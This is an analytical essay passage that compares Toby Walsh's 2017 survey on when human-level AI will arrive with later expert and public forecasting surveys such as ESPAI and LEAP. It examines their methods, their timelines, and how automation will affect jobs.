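None of this means that human-level AI is far away. In the same paper, a year before his survey, Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was "just 30 or 40 years away", or between 2046 and 2056. Someone could also accept his experts' estimate of 2061 and expect an explosive takeoff a year later.

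Walsh blurs the two questions in *2062*. In an extract on Scroll.in, he describes the singularity as one reason people believe that machines will reach human-level intelligence quickly. But many arguments for a singularity, including the ones he then criticises, are about what would happen after machines reached that level.

The make-up of Müller and Bostrom's sample affects the forecasts of what happens after HLMI far more than the forecasts of when HLMI arrives. Respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The AGI researchers' median was 90% and the most-cited authors' was 50%. On average, the AGI researchers also gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", against 8% for the most-cited authors. Walsh's objection that AGI researchers dominated the sample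 would have been much stronger if he had criticised the overall figures on these questions.

### Walsh's own forecasts since the survey

Walsh's own dates became later after the survey. In the extract from *2062*, he wrote that he and most of his colleagues thought it would be "at least half a century" before computers matched humans, and that it might take a century or more. Half a century from 2018 is 2068, so he apparently expected the match to come later than the date in his title. In *The World in 2062*, Walsh (2021) put himself among the majority of AI researchers who thought it might take between 50 and 100 years, that is, until between 2071 and 2121. He gave no probability in either place, and "matching humans" may mean more than HLMI does, so these ranges are only roughly comparable with his survey's medians.

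By July 2025, he was describing a change in the opposite direction. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, an article for China Daily, Walsh (2025) wrote that many people's timelines for AGI were "rapidly shrinking". He cited predictions of 2026 from Elon Musk, "2026 or 2027" from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and 2029 from Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA. He contrasted these with the views of two scientists. Yann LeCun expected AGI to take several more decades, and Gary Marcus had said "maybe 10 or 100 years".

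Musk and Amodei run companies trying to build advanced AI, and Huang sells the chips those companies need. All three have at least as much reason for optimism as the AGI researchers whose early dates Walsh discounted in 2017. In 2025, though, he linked the shrinking timelines to the enormous investment in AI, which he said was "paying off".

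## How AI Impacts recorded the survey, and how its forecasts look now

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, keeps a public record of evidence about when AI might match human abilities, and also surveys AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads those surveys, acknowledges in *FAQ* (2025), a post about their methods, that the group has links to the AI safety community. The group nonetheless takes no side on its page about Walsh's survey.

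On that page, AI Impacts gives Walsh's definition of HLMI, describes the three groups and the eight questions, and reproduces the main results. It leaves out his conclusion that society might have more time than the public fears. It notes that people who gave earlier dates also marked more jobs as at risk, but does not repeat his claim that one explains the other. It does not rate his method. It queries the two totals for the non-experts but raises no other problem with the sample, and it does not mention the missing response rates or what readers had read in the article before they clicked through to the survey.

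AI Impacts dates the survey to 2016 in its opening line, but correctly gives January and February 2017 further down. It also makes a less obvious mistake that probably matters more, presenting Walsh's figures on the age, education and income of The Conversation's readers as data he collected on his 548 non-expert volunteers. This makes the volunteers look better documented than they are.

Walsh's survey also appears in AI Impacts' wiki list of 20 surveys, last updated in January 2024. His three groups share one row of 849 people, whereas Müller and Bostrom's four groups have a row each and count as four surveys. Weighting each row equally would therefore give Müller and Bostrom's 170 answers four times the total weight of Walsh's 849.

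The summary above the table is out of date. AI Impacts writes that in surveys after 2016, the median dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI fall in the 2030s, except for one in 2046. But the table lists 2026 for Walsh's non-experts, 2029 for a 2022 survey and 2027 for a 2023 survey. The summary would have been true of the expert surveys from 2017 to 2019, so AI Impacts probably didn't revise it when it added the later ones. A reader who sees only the summary will think researchers' dates for a 10% chance have moved later, but they moved earlier in the two newest surveys.

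### The same year from a different question

AI Impacts calls its own series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2016 its respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, the same date Walsh's AI experts gave a few months later. The match is not clear evidence that the two groups agreed, because the ESPAI used a stricter definition of HLMI, covering every task, which should lead to later dates. It also asked half of its respondents for probabilities for given years, a format that tends to produce later dates too.

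The ESPAI date should therefore have been later than Walsh's. Perhaps the machine-learning researchers in the ESPAI were more optimistic than Walsh's broader group, or perhaps judging 70 occupations first made Walsh's respondents more cautious. The surveys also calculated their dates differently. Grace and her colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, while Walsh took medians of the dates people ticked.

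The ESPAI provides good evidence that thinking about occupations makes people more cautious. Each time, the researchers asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these dates for an even chance:

| ESPAI | Every task | Every occupation |
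|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The dates in the right-hand column should therefore be no later than those on the left, yet they are 69 to 104 years later. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI. The difference must come mainly from how the researchers asked.

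Grace and her colleagues do not know which feature of the questions is responsible. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about such a job will plausibly put the automation of all jobs very far off.

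Walsh's question falls somewhere between these two. It followed a list of jobs but asked only about most professions, so respondents didn't have to imagine machines taking over the last one. Without the list, his experts' forecast might have been earlier than 2061, possibly by decades.

As a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at those rates, the median researcher's area would reach that level 19 years after 2023. This is much closer to the 24 years given by the HLMI question than to the 93 given by the occupations question, which is some reason to trust the HLMI question more.

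### Researchers' dates after 2017

Most of the later surveys stayed close to 2060 until 2023. The exception is a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who questioned people at three AI conferences. These are the dates on AI Impacts' list, with the distance to the 50% date added:

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Years to 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
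| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | not given | 45 |
| Walsh 2017, AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 44 |
| Gruetzemacher 2018 | 164 | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 | 56 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 | 40 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 | 38 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 | 24 |

The definitions vary, so small differences between rows mean little. The three ESPAI rows are comparable because Grace's team kept the question the same. The 50% date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following year, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

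*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, raises the possibility that this was not a real change of mind. According to the review, people have long tended to predict human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years, whatever the current year, and the 2023 survey's 24 years fit that pattern. But under that habit, the predicted date would move one year later every year. The ESPAI respondents kept roughly the same date for six years and then moved it sharply earlier, so the habit cannot explain the change by itself.

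The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this change in who answered is not a good explanation either, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Two of the new venues were AAAI and IJCAI, the conferences from which Walsh drew his AI experts.

The 2047 date also combines answers to two question formats. People who gave probabilities for set years put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while people who gave years, as all of Walsh's respondents did, put it 17 years away, in 2040. Researchers answering in Walsh's format in 2023 therefore gave almost the same date as readers of The Conversation had in 2017, though under a stricter definition than his.

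AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024. In October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts' blog still had no post on them in May 2026.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has repeatedly surveyed the same panel. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also includes about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

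The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050.

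That 2050 isn't directly comparable with Walsh's 2061, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. With that included, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The experts also gave 2065 as the date by which the chance would be 75% if AGI comes before 2100. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%, which gives about 2057 or 2058. Combining medians like this is rough, but it suggests that the panel's forecast was only a few years earlier than that of Walsh's AI experts. The tasks were easier in that they excluded physical work, but harder in that the machine had to beat a top professional instead of a typical one.

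Other forecasters expect much earlier dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as evidence grew that AI was speeding up AI research. Sentinel's date is thirty years earlier than the LEAP experts', so Walsh could not appeal to an expert consensus today for either an early or a late date.

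Researchers' attitudes have also moved far from Walsh's advice to dampen public expectations. In a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

### The public is now the cautious group

A 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe suggests that early dates were not peculiar to Walsh's readers, who had volunteered after reading his article. Zhang and Dafoe questioned a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, whose answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. That was 13 years earlier than the date from Walsh's readers, though the two surveys used different definitions.

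In more recent comparisons, the public has instead expected slower progress than experts. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the public predicted less progress in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. For instance, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the public expected 12%. In spring 2026, experts gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the public gave an even chance of this by 2037.

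Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found a much wider gap between the American public and Anthropic's staff. They report that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff are about as far from a neutral sample as the AGI researchers Walsh distrusted, but the LEAP experts, who come from many fields, also differ from the public in the same direction.

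Part of this reversal may come from differences in the questions. People can answer a question about "most human professions" from a general impression of where technology is heading, but a question about ride-hailing trips or eight-hour software tasks is more definite, and people may well be bolder about the general one. None of these newer surveys includes a public date for HLMI to compare with Walsh's 2039. Still, researchers' dates for HLMI have moved much earlier since 2017, and the LEAP public's view of AI's likely impact by 2040 hardly changed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. It would be unwise to keep using Walsh's results as evidence that the public expects too much too soon.

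### What December 2026 can settle

Only one of Walsh's nine median dates has arrived, the readers' median of 2026 for a 10% chance of HLMI. HLMI does not yet exist if "profession" is read widely enough to include bus drivers and dishwashers. This does not prove the readers wrong, because they gave it only a 10% chance by then.

HLMI has not arrived, which counts very slightly against the readers' forecast. If the AI experts' 10% chance by 2035 was spread evenly over the 18 years from 2017, they gave about a 5% chance by 2026. They therefore gave about a 95% chance to HLMI not arriving by now, and the readers gave 90%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally good should now favour the experts' by about 51 to 49. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave this only about an even chance, so by the same calculation the odds in favour of Walsh's experts over them are almost two to one.

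The other eight dates are still in the future, and the job forecasts covered the two decades to 2037. Until then, the best evidence is indirect and comes from how well researchers have predicted smaller steps and which kinds of work machines can already do.

Researchers have often predicted programming milestones too late. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours notes that ESPAI respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, respondents expected this in 2025, although 80,000 Hours points out that AI could perhaps do it already.

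Something similar happened with longer software tasks. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the spring 2026 LEAP survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The experts expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours, before the survey closed.

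Researchers have not underestimated the speed of progress in every area. Grace and colleagues found that later ESPAI respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks judged in 2016. They also gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date for AI researchers, the only other occupation in the survey. The first three jobs involve physical work or dealing with customers in person, while AI research is mostly done at a computer.

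Many of the 70 jobs on Walsh's list are physical, and AI has progressed less in these than in programming. Even in driving, where the technology is well advanced, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The LEAP definition of AGI avoids this problem by leaving out physical work, but Walsh's definition includes it unless "profession" means only desk work.

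If "most professions" means most desk jobs, the evidence favours the readers' 2039 over the experts' 2061, but only moderately, because the LEAP experts still see an even chance of AGI by the late 2050s. If the phrase covers manual work as well, the evidence hardly favours one date over the other. Even if 2039 turns out to be closer, this will not show that the readers understood AI better. They may have been too optimistic about the technology they knew in 2017 and then lucky that a different one, large language models, came along.

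### A job that machines can do is not a lost job

Technical writing is now the clearest example of why employment forecasts, which Walsh used, are a poor way to judge what machines can do. Language models can draft long documents, but employers may keep writers to check the drafts, or may want more documents when each one costs less.

Past employment figures do not show a wave of losses either. In a 2022 article, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers on automation often cite as examples, using employment data from 1999 onward and its own projections to 2029. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses. The article predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the earlier warnings than about the effects of current models.

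Forecasters still expect capabilities to change faster than employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, skilled forecasters and the public. All four groups expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only small falls in the share of people who have or are looking for work. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, much less than the 6.8% that *Introducing LEAP* gets by extending the existing trend.

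Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and US workers. They looked at each group separately, whereas Walsh drew a single trend line through experts and readers together. Their result makes it more likely that Walsh's link between early dates and long lists of threatened jobs would also have appeared within each of his groups. However, it concerns people's expectations, which have not yet been tested against what employers do.
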